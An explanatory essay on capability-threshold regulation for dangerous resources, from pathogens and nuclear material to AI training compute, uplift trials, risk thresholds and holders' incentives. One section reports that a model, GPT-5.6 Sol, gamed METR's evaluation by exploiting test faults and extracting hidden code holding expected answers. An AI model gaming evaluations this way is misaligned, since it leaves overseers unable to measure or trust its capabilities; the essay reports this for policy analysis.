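# Caps, Licences and Compelled Oversight for Holders of Dangerous Capabilities

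## What is a capability-threshold regime?

A capability-threshold regime is a set of rules that ties the duties of a state, organisation or person to how much harm they are able to cause. Most criminal law forbids harmful acts and punishes those who commit them. A capability-threshold regime applies earlier, when someone gains control of a resource that makes mass harm possible, and it binds holders who have done nothing wrong and never intend to. Governments have written such rules for weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, dangerous pathogens and, more recently, the very large amounts of computing power that companies use to train advanced AI models.

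Some rules require a holder to give up the capability or stay below a limit. Others require a licence, permission that an authority grants in advance and can take back. Others let the holder keep the capability on condition that it discloses what it has and admits inspectors. Much of the policy debate is about which duty suits which resource, and whether anyone can enforce it.

### The parts of the regime

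A capability-threshold regime has six parts: a holder, a resource, a threshold, a duty, a verifier and a sanction. For example, a university laboratory in the United States may want to keep live anthrax bacteria. The university is the holder, and the culture is the resource. The bacterium is on a federal list of dangerous agents, and the threshold is possession of any live culture of a listed strain. The duty is to register with the government and, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), to assess the suitability of employees who will have access. Federal agencies act as the verifier by vetting the same employees and inspecting the laboratory. The sanction is loss of registration, after which the university can no longer lawfully keep the bacteria.

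A capability threshold is, strictly, a level of dangerous ability, but ability is hard to measure directly. In this example, nobody measures how many people the laboratory could kill. Rule-writers therefore use a proxy threshold, which is something they can list, count or weigh that tends to go with the ability, such as a named organism, kilograms of plutonium, or the number of arithmetic operations in an AI training run. The proxy can miss some of the danger. Bostrom points out that the American rules concentrate on biological samples, while the danger lies increasingly in information and technology. He adds that no global body coordinates such rules, so a bad actor can look for a country with laxer ones.

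### Why duties might follow ability

Nearly everyone who works with anthrax means well, and a rule based on ability burdens all of them to guard against a very few. The case for such a rule begins with what an outsider can observe. Transpolitica's *Trustable monitoring*, an essay from a futurist group, lists four conditions that together create the danger from weapons of mass destruction: a technology must be usable as a weapon, somebody must want to use it, that person must be able to get the materials, and the plan must escape notice. An inspector has the best chance of checking access to materials. People can keep a grievance to themselves and will work hard to conceal a plan, but materials are harder to hide because they have sellers, shipping records and storage.

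The same essay compares such a regime to drink-driving law. A police officer with a breathalyser does not have to show that the driver meant to hurt anyone, because a reading over the limit is enough. The parallel is loose, since blood alcohol measures impairment rather than power, but the legal form is much the same. In both cases an outsider tests against a numerical limit, and exceeding it is punishable even if no harm has occurred.

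Making people pay for damage afterwards, the usual remedy for carelessness, also fails at this scale. A factory that pollutes a river can fund the clean-up, and expecting the bill gives it a reason to take care. No laboratory could pay for a pandemic, and many of the victims would not be alive to claim compensation. Bostrom makes a related point by imagining much worse global warming. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, so governments could hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who slipped through, but they could not tolerate even one offender if a single act could kill millions.

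### One holder is enough

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly this matters. Suppose that N holders each have the same chance, q, of misusing their capability in a given year, and that each acts independently of the rest. One holder gets through the year without misuse with probability 1 − q. All N do so with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is about 1.0% with 10 holders and about 63% with 1,000. Over ten years, these figures rise to about 9.5% and more than 99.99%. Each holder is equally dangerous in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of holders. For 1,000 holders to present the same yearly risk as 10, q would have to fall a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

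Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same formula to ask how long a civilisation lasts when several parties each have the means to end it. With 1,000 such parties and a yearly chance of 0.1% each, the median survival time is about 0.7 years. To estimate how many people might one day have such means, he searched eight years of articles on genetic techniques in a medical database and found about 1.5 million distinct author names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more articles. He says that far fewer people engineer organisms today. The figure is an estimate of how many people have relevant skills, and they would count as holders only if some new technique made mass harm easy for people with that training.

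The formula assumes that holders act independently and are equally likely to misuse the capability, but real holders don't meet these assumptions. If they react to the same crisis or copy each other, a year with no misuse is more likely than the formula implies, and so is a year with several misuses. Differences between holders make misuse more likely than the formula implies. If 999 out of 1,000 would never misuse the capability and one is certain to, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of misuse is 100%. Sotos includes folly, incompetence and equipment that does not fail safely in q, as well as malice. Bostrom describes what he and two colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse": when many well-meaning people each judge separately whether to do something unwise, such as publishing a weapon design, somebody will probably misjudge and do it.

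A rule that counts a state as one holder can miss the many people inside it who could act. Sotos estimates that about two people could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. But Bostrom cites the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who said that American presidents delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command for much of the Cold War. Even more officers had the physical means to launch but not the authority.

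### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper places the worry about many holders within a broader theory, in which invention is like drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. It also cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

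Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it. A ban on nuclear physics would have led students to guess at the reason. Once the method became public, governments would have had to confiscate glass and batteries and raid private homes, while people with all sorts of motives destroyed cities. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

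The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom finds it plausible that this residual includes more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He leaves open whether the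 hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He argues that changing people's motives would not help much. Nobody knows, even to within a few powers of ten, how few willing people a future technology would require, so he suggests that halving the number of willing people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. This is a further reason to limit access.

A threshold should reflect both how destructive a capability is and how easy it is to use. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five who need a year to build one small nuclear device, a capability that might not threaten civilisation as a whole. It would if the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release. The threshold for agents that spread by themselves should therefore be very low.

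"Easy nukes" also shows where a capability-threshold regime stops working. The rules need a resource scarce enough to track, such as enriched uranium, and window glass is too common. For a danger made from ordinary materials, Bostrom sees no general answer short of intensive surveillance backed by strong global governance. Having few holders does not guarantee safety either. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, two superpowers would each gain so much by attacking first that mutual fear could start a war. N is only two, but q is large, so the remedy has to change what the holders stand to gain.

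### Could defence keep up?

The arithmetic so far treats every attempt at misuse as a success. But technology also helps the people trying to stop misuse, and if defence keeps pace, restrictions on holders may do more harm than good. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the best-known form of this view as the "defensive acceleration" agenda of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who accepts that attack and defence are unequal in biology but thinks future technology could shift the balance towards defence.

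History offers limited encouragement that the balance between offense and defense is stable. Deaths in conflict show no obvious long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons, which the writer Maxwell Tabarrok takes as a sign that the balance rarely moves. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths do not measure the balance, because it is a relation between two particular adversaries, usually over a particular territory, and a worldwide total cannot show it. This seems right, and a record made up mostly of wars between armies is also weak evidence about lone attackers who do not fear retaliation.

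A more serious difficulty is how much defence has to achieve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic because protection would have to work in every domain where a weapon of mass destruction is possible, and because suicide attackers are hard to deter. Biology is the hardest case. Sotos writes that after a release, unless people have already been vaccinated, defenders must detect the outbreak, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses, and distribute and administer them, all before the disease takes hold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It cites one study that finds biosecurity currently favours attack,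 and it treats how to steer the balance between attack and defence as an open question.

The objection therefore limits where threshold rules belong but does not defeat them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that technologies which favour defence should spread widely, and that only those which favour attack and could cause catastrophe should be restricted. Somebody then has to classify each resource separately. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) casts doubt on whether anyone can define a single balance even within cybersecurity, since the term can refer to the likelihood of attack, the damage done or the effort required. The classifications will also go out of date, and Bostrom himself speaks of vulnerabilities that open and close. For example, a cheap, fast, broad vaccine platform would be a good reason to raise a pathogen threshold.

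### Caps, oversight and who decides

Arguments about these rules often conflate two distinctions. The first is between a cap, which is an upper limit on what a holder may have or do, and oversight, which means that someone else checks the holder, with consequences for failure. The second is between what a holder accepts by choice and what the law or a binding treaty requires. Caps and oversight can each be voluntary or required, which gives four combinations.

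| | Voluntary | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| **Cap** | Before the Manhattan Project, Szilard persuades some fellow physicists not to publish on nuclear fission | The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limits the battleship tonnage of five navies and provides for no inspectors |
| **Oversight** | The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty let international inspectors into some civilian nuclear plants | Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, plants that make certain chemicals above a set tonnage must declare them and admit inspectors |

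An AI company that promises to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready has adopted a voluntary cap. A law that makes the same company publish its test results and admit an auditor imposes oversight. Calling both "regulation", or both "safety commitments", hides the fact that the promise isn't legally required and the law doesn't limit what the company can build.

A cap mostly reduces either N or the damage each holder can do. Oversight mostly reduces q, by screening people out and catching preparations early. Voluntary caps and oversight have a selection problem. Szilard's campaign met resistance from the very physicists it needed, who wanted their work in print or regarded openness as sacred. If the holders who refuse a limit are also the most likely to misuse the capability, agreement from 990 out of 1,000 may remove very little of the risk.

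A licence covers both cells of the mandatory column because it is a conditional cap with oversight attached. Anyone without a licence faces a cap of zero. The authority lifts the cap for applicants who meet its conditions and accept inspection, and reimposes it after a serious breach. The anthrax laboratory works under this type of arrangement. Bostrom suggests extending the approach in biology by using licensing requirements to discourage amateur bioengineering and having a small number of closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers would not own the machines. That would cut the number of holders from everyone with a synthesis machine to a handful of firms, few enough for an inspector to visit.

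## How can a dangerous capability be measured?

An inspector in the anthrax laboratory can read the organism's name off a vial, and a nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium. An AI model has no comparable measure, because it is a very large file of numbers, and the same file might help one person design a vaccine and another plan an attack. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed five quantities for setting AI thresholds, but each would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

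| Threshold | What it measures | Who can check it | Dangers it misses | Harmless cases it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Total arithmetic operations in training a model | The developer, and the cloud company that rents out the computers | Efficient small models, and models that work for a long time on each answer | Large models with no dangerous skills |
| **Tested capability** | What a model, or a person using it, can do in a trial | The developer, or an outside tester with access to the model | Abilities that the testers fail to draw out | High scores that don't carry over to real tasks |
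| **Estimated risk** | How likely a harm is, and how severe | Someone with both company data and intelligence on attackers | Rare events with no track record | Harms that existing defences would stop |
| **Company size** | Revenue or research spending | Auditors and tax authorities | A small firm with a dangerous model | A big spender whose research is safe |
| **Hardware held** | Operations per second that a holder's computers can perform | Chip sellers, data-centre operators and visiting inspectors | Rented or scattered machines | A weather-forecasting centre |

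### Counting operations

Training compute is the measure that lawmakers have used most. To train a language model, a company feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. A common rule of thumb for the total number of operations (FLOP) is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

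The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only that fraction.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well over the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in an American executive order that has since been revoked. The same model would fall below the European threshold if it were trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and it would need about 42 trillion to exceed the American one.

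An outsider can check the figure by counting chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated speed for a week, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Our example would therefore need 20,000 of these chips for nine and a half weeks, and longer in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed. The cloud company that rents them out knows roughly how much computing it has sold, even if it never sees the model. The developer can also calculate the figure before training starts, so an authority can learn about a model before it exists and can be tested.

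Another advantage of a high compute threshold, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out, is that it automatically exempts small developers, because the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Counting the computing used to train a model is harder than the formula suggests. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list questions that a statute would have to settle. They ask whether to count the computing a company uses when one model writes training text for another, how to count a run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and when training ends if a model keeps learning while customers use it.

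Whether refinement after the initial training run counts can decide whether a model exceeds a regulatory compute threshold. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the initial large run, partly because later refinement usually added about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the cases they knew of. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that refinement took 10% to 20% of total compute, with many observers expecting more. If a company uses 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP on the initial run and refinement makes up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. The model then exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if refinement is counted.

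### How a fixed line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then an ability that takes C operations today will take C / r^t after t years. Suppose it takes 10^26 FLOP now:

- At a threefold fall each year, it takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later.
- At a sixfold fall, it takes 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23.

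These rates are illustrations, and the real rate is uncertain and probably differs between abilities. But even a fairly recent line can be out of date. At the threefold rate, the compute needed for the ability falls below the European 10^25 line after about two years and one month, and at the sixfold rate after about 15 months.

A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad over time. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If that continued, a company training at 10^26 FLOP today would be training at 6.4 × 10^27 in three years. A model at the old threshold would then use 1/64 of the leading models' training compute and be much cheaper to make than it is now, so many more companies would have one. An unrevised threshold would cover a growing number of models that nobody considers advanced, while missing small models with an ability that once worried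 the rule's drafters.

It is therefore not obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler give greater efficiency as a reason to lower it. Their reasons to raise it include evidence that models just above it are fairly harmless, and the burden on less wealthy developers it covers. Some laws provide for revision. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the EU thresholds itself, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold.

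### Computing after training

A more awkward problem is that companies can now make a model more capable after training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it performs better on many tasks when it has more time to reason. They add that o1-mini, a much smaller version, outdid many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the training threshold of 10^26 operations in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month.

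The threshold counts only the computation used in training, not the computation used to run the model afterwards. Producing a token takes only about two operations per parameter, because the model isn't being trained. For our 400-billion-parameter example, a 10,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10^15 FLOP. If a user asks for a thousand answers and keeps the best one, that takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, which is less than a four-millionth of the computation used in training.

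Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance that a model solves a problem. The formula that gave the chance of at least one misuse among many holders also gives the chance of at least one success in many tries. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 tries and 95% in 300. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily recognise a success, for example when code either breaks into a test machine or doesn't. They help less when the model makes the same mistake each time, or when each try takes a week in a laboratory.

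*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways, identified by earlier researchers, to stay under a training-compute threshold. A developer can refine a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or use a lot of computing power when the model is run. Only the last needs no extra training. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. Ansari cites no measurement for this hundredfold gap, so it is best read as an illustration. Heim and Koessler give a lower range for improvements after training in general, equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Even a tenfold gain would equal the difference between the European and American thresholds.

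Regulators also lose some early warning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from larger training runs, governments could watch for it by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict the next model's capabilities. Gains from better reasoning methods leave fewer such traces.

One response is to measure the hardware. Heim and Koessler note that the American executive order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity per second, whatever their owners did with them. A cluster of 20,000 A100 chips can perform about 6.2 × 10^18 operations per second, so at full speed it would reach 10^26 operations in about 185 days. It could instead spend that time running a trained model to answer questions, so a hardware threshold covers computing that a training threshold leaves out.

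But an inspector who measures capacity learns what a holder could do and little about what it is doing. The weather centre in the table may own a cluster as large as an AI company's. A developer can rent chips instead of owning them, or spread its work over several sites that are each below the limit. Anyone who downloads or steals a finished model can run it on far fewer machines than its developer needed to train it. A hardware threshold is therefore better at finding those who might build a dangerous model than those who might misuse one.

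### Testing what a model can do

An alternative is to test for the dangerous ability directly. A company might decide, for instance, that a model needs stronger safeguards once it gives a beginner substantial help with making a biological weapon. The company would then measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing the task compared with doing without it.

The easiest tests to run are written questions, and by early 2025 the results looked alarming. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. But a terrorist would have to do the laboratory work, and good written answers may not be much help to someone with no laboratory experience.

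In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were turned off. Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool.

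Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core sequence, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference too small to mean much. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It also had more people reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

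The models may still have helped despite this result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a rule imposed new duties once a model doubled a novice's chance of success at a task like these, the largest public trial of its kind could not have shown whether the models had reached that threshold, because a factor of two is well inside the estimated range.

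The trial may also have understated or overstated what would happen outside it. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model, and more practised users might have got more help from it. But the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to find the materials and connect the steps. All the participants were novices, so nobody can infer from the results whether a model that helps beginners only a little might help a trained team a good deal.

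In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers describes how hard it is to fit such trials around commercial releases. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and companies launched four new leading models during it. A company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The organiser proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This seems sensible for models that a company keeps on its own servers, because it can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows that a model is dangerous. It doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, since the company can't recall the copies.

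METR (2026) ran into a different difficulty when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives a model software tasks, measures each task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the test or used methods that the task had ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

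The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the resulting 11.3 hours roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours at nearly seven working weeks. If a rule had set its threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been below it with cheating counted as failure and above it under the other two scoring methods. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work, but finding and exploiting a loophole is also a skill, and in cybersecurity it may be the one that a threshold is meant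 to detect.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, it still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That is a reasonable way to reach a judgement, but it is much less direct than reading a number off a breathalyser.

The evaluation also shows how much outside testers depend on the company. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its raw reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

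A law that applied only on the basis of test results might discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company has a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if finding one would bring it under regulation. The duty to test therefore has to depend on something other than test results.

### Estimating the risk itself

A model's abilities matter because of the harm they might lead to, so some researchers would rather set limits on that harm than on the abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. Under American aviation rules, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a member of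 the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

The main attraction of a risk threshold is that it directly limits the danger people care about. A harmless model can exceed a compute threshold but not an accurate risk threshold. Risk can also be measured in common units, such as expected deaths, so a company can compare hacking threats with biological ones and divide its safety budget accordingly. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk was found is acceptable. Because the limit does not prescribe safeguards, companies can look for cheaper or better ones.

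The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues accept, is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A simple calculation shows how much an estimate needs. For biological attacks by novices, one might write

extra successful attacks a year = attempts a year × chance of success without AI × (uplift − 1)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. With the 1.4-fold uplift from the laboratory trial, AI would add 0.0004 successful attacks a year, or one every 2,500 years. At the top of the trial's range, it would add one about every 600 years. With 100 attempts a year, these added attacks would be ten times as frequent. An expensive trial narrows down only one of the three factors, the uplift, and only if uplift at laboratory tasks carries over to whole attacks, which it may not. In the Forecasting Research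 Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

Expert judgement has to fill the gaps, and its record here is discouraging. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the trial's AI group and 12% of its internet group would finish the core sequence. Both predictions were far too high, even though the question was narrow and would be answered within months. Questions about pandemics that have never happened are much harder to answer.

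The information needed for a good estimate is divided between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about who might want to attack and how well prepared society is. Companies also benefit from a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, such as planning it or acquiring materials, which would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate in their favour.

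Somebody then has to decide how much risk is too much, and regulators disagree widely even about familiar hazards. For events that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that a British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly chance of 1 in a million, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels rules out even 1 in a billion.

The choice of baseline for measuring added danger is contentious. A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because a rival's is already available, and the rival can make the same argument. The total risk then keeps rising, even though each release looks almost harmless compared with the last one.

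Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is tolerable, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then test for them. The risk estimate would inform the capability threshold but not determine it alone. This is a modest role, but it would at least oblige companies to explain why they set the threshold where they did.

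### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the measurement problem by basing rules on who builds the models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is illustrative. An accountant can check a developer's spending without knowing how a model works, and nobody has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

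They also argue that many dangers don't belong to any single model. A foreign government may steal a valuable algorithm that a company has guarded badly, or the company may fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It may also combine a highly capable model that knows little biology with a weaker one that has dangerous biological data. A rule that applies to models one at a time could miss all of these dangers.

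Regulators can approve a drug as a product because, once it has left the factory, it rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does. A bank's failings can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so much financial regulation applies to the institution. AI models that are in constant use, and that companies keep modifying, look more like financial products than drugs.

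Courts and regulators have long experience of treating related firms as one, and few companies spend enough to need watching, so a company probably couldn't escape oversight by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. The more serious problem is that firms that spend far less may also gain dangerous abilities. If efficiency improves at anything like the rates above, a much smaller firm may be able to build a model in a few years that only a billion-dollar developer can build today. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but they admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. Their proposal is therefore a way to oversee the largest developers, and it would need other measures alongside it if smaller firms could also build dangerous models.

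Revenue is an even less reliable guide to dangerous capability than research spending. A well-funded start-up can build an advanced model before it has sold anything, while a supermarket chain with enormous sales may do no AI research. Revenue is more useful for judging which companies can afford to comply.

### A cheap test, then a close one

Measures that outsiders can easily check are poor guides to danger, and the better guides are slow, expensive or uncertain. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using training compute as a first filter. A company whose model exceeds the compute threshold would have to notify the authority and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. Koessler and colleagues add risk estimates to help decide which test results should cause concern.

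Under this arrangement, it matters much less that compute is a crude measure. If a harmless model is above the line, its developer has to do some unnecessary tests and paperwork. A dangerous model below the line is a bigger problem, because nobody examines it. Imagine that developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and that the filter selects 60 for close testing, including 8 of the 10. Even a perfect test would find only those 8. To find the other 2, an authority would have to lower the line or add another criterion for selecting models.

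There are several other ways to decide which models the rules cover. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, which would cover a model trained with modest compute that millions of people rely on. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company under the rules, including its smaller models. That would have covered a model like o1-mini if its developer had also trained one above that threshold.

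A layered system also needs a rule for when the close test is inconclusive, as it was for the novices and GPT-5.6 Sol. Heim and Koessler would allow an authority to require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the compute line, and to lift them later if they prove unnecessary. The developer would then have a reason to pay for better tests, because an unclear result would leave the precautions in place.

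## Why would a holder accept a cap, a licence or an inspector?

An authority can test only the AI models it knows about and inspect only the laboratories and stockpiles it can find. Threshold rules therefore depend heavily on holders coming forward, but a holder that expects trouble if it does may keep quiet. A small model with invented numbers illustrates when a holder would keep quiet.

### One holder's choice

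Suppose a holder values its capability at V, in money or any other unit. It has three options:

- It can declare the capability and accept oversight, which costs C in paperwork, safeguards and lost secrecy. It ends up with V − C.
- It can conceal the capability. With probability p the authority finds out and imposes a penalty F, so the holder can expect V − pF on average.
- It can surrender the capability in return for a benefit S, such as a payment or the profit from a safer substitute.

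Declaring beats concealing when V − C is greater than V − pF, which simplifies to C < pF. V drops out, so how much a holder values its capability doesn't affect the choice between declaring and concealing. V does matter for surrender, which is the best option only when S exceeds both V − C and V − pF.

With V = 100 and F = 150, the choice depends on the cost of oversight and the chance of detection:

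| Cost of oversight (C) | Chance of detection (p) | Payoff from declaring | Payoff from concealing | Better of the two | Surrenders if S exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 80 | 85 | Conceal | 85 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 80 | 55 | Declare | 80 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 40 | 55 | Conceal | 55 |

If an authority triples the burden of oversight without getting better at detection, a holder that was cooperating will start concealing its capability. To restore cooperation, the authority would have to raise the probability of detection, p, above 0.4 or the fine, F, above 200. A company cannot pay a fine larger than what it owns, which limits how far F can rise. Increasing the burden of oversight, C, makes surrender more attractive until C reaches 45. Above that level, a holder that didn't surrender would conceal its capability rather than accept oversight, so raising C further gives it no more reason to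 surrender.

The calculation assumes that a holder keeps its capability after the authority catches it. If the authority also confiscates the capability, a holder that is caught loses F + V, or 250. The holder then declares in all three rows, because the expected loss from hiding rises to 25 in the first row and 75 in the other two. Confiscation also takes the most from the holders that value the capability most. Confiscation works for drums of chemicals, but an authority cannot reliably take back a pathogen recipe or a model file that someone has already copied.

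Customers can sometimes punish a developer that ignores safety precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers who choose in each round whether to follow such precautions. A developer that ignores them may be found out, and then nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. This works only if customers learn about the lapse and care about it.

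A licence adds the risk of refusal. Suppose the authority refuses a fraction r of applicants, who cannot go back to hiding because they have revealed themselves. Applying is worth (1 − r)V − C, so it beats concealment only when C + rV < pF. In the second row of the table, the holder stops applying once the authority refuses more than a quarter of applicants. If the holder valued the capability at 200, it would stop at one in eight. A strict licensing authority with mediocre detection therefore risks driving away the applicants who want the capability most.

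### Who accepts a voluntary cap

If nobody requires oversight or punishes concealment, a holder can keep the full value of its capability. It will then accept a voluntary cap only if S is greater than V.

If five holders value their capabilities at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each is offered a benefit worth 50 to give them up, the first two will accept. The number of holders falls by 40%, but the three who remain are those who value their capabilities most. They may have good reasons, as a hospital does when it uses a radioactive source to treat patients, but anyone who plans to use a capability for harm is likely to be among them. At the other extreme, a company gives up nothing by promising not to build something it never planned to build.

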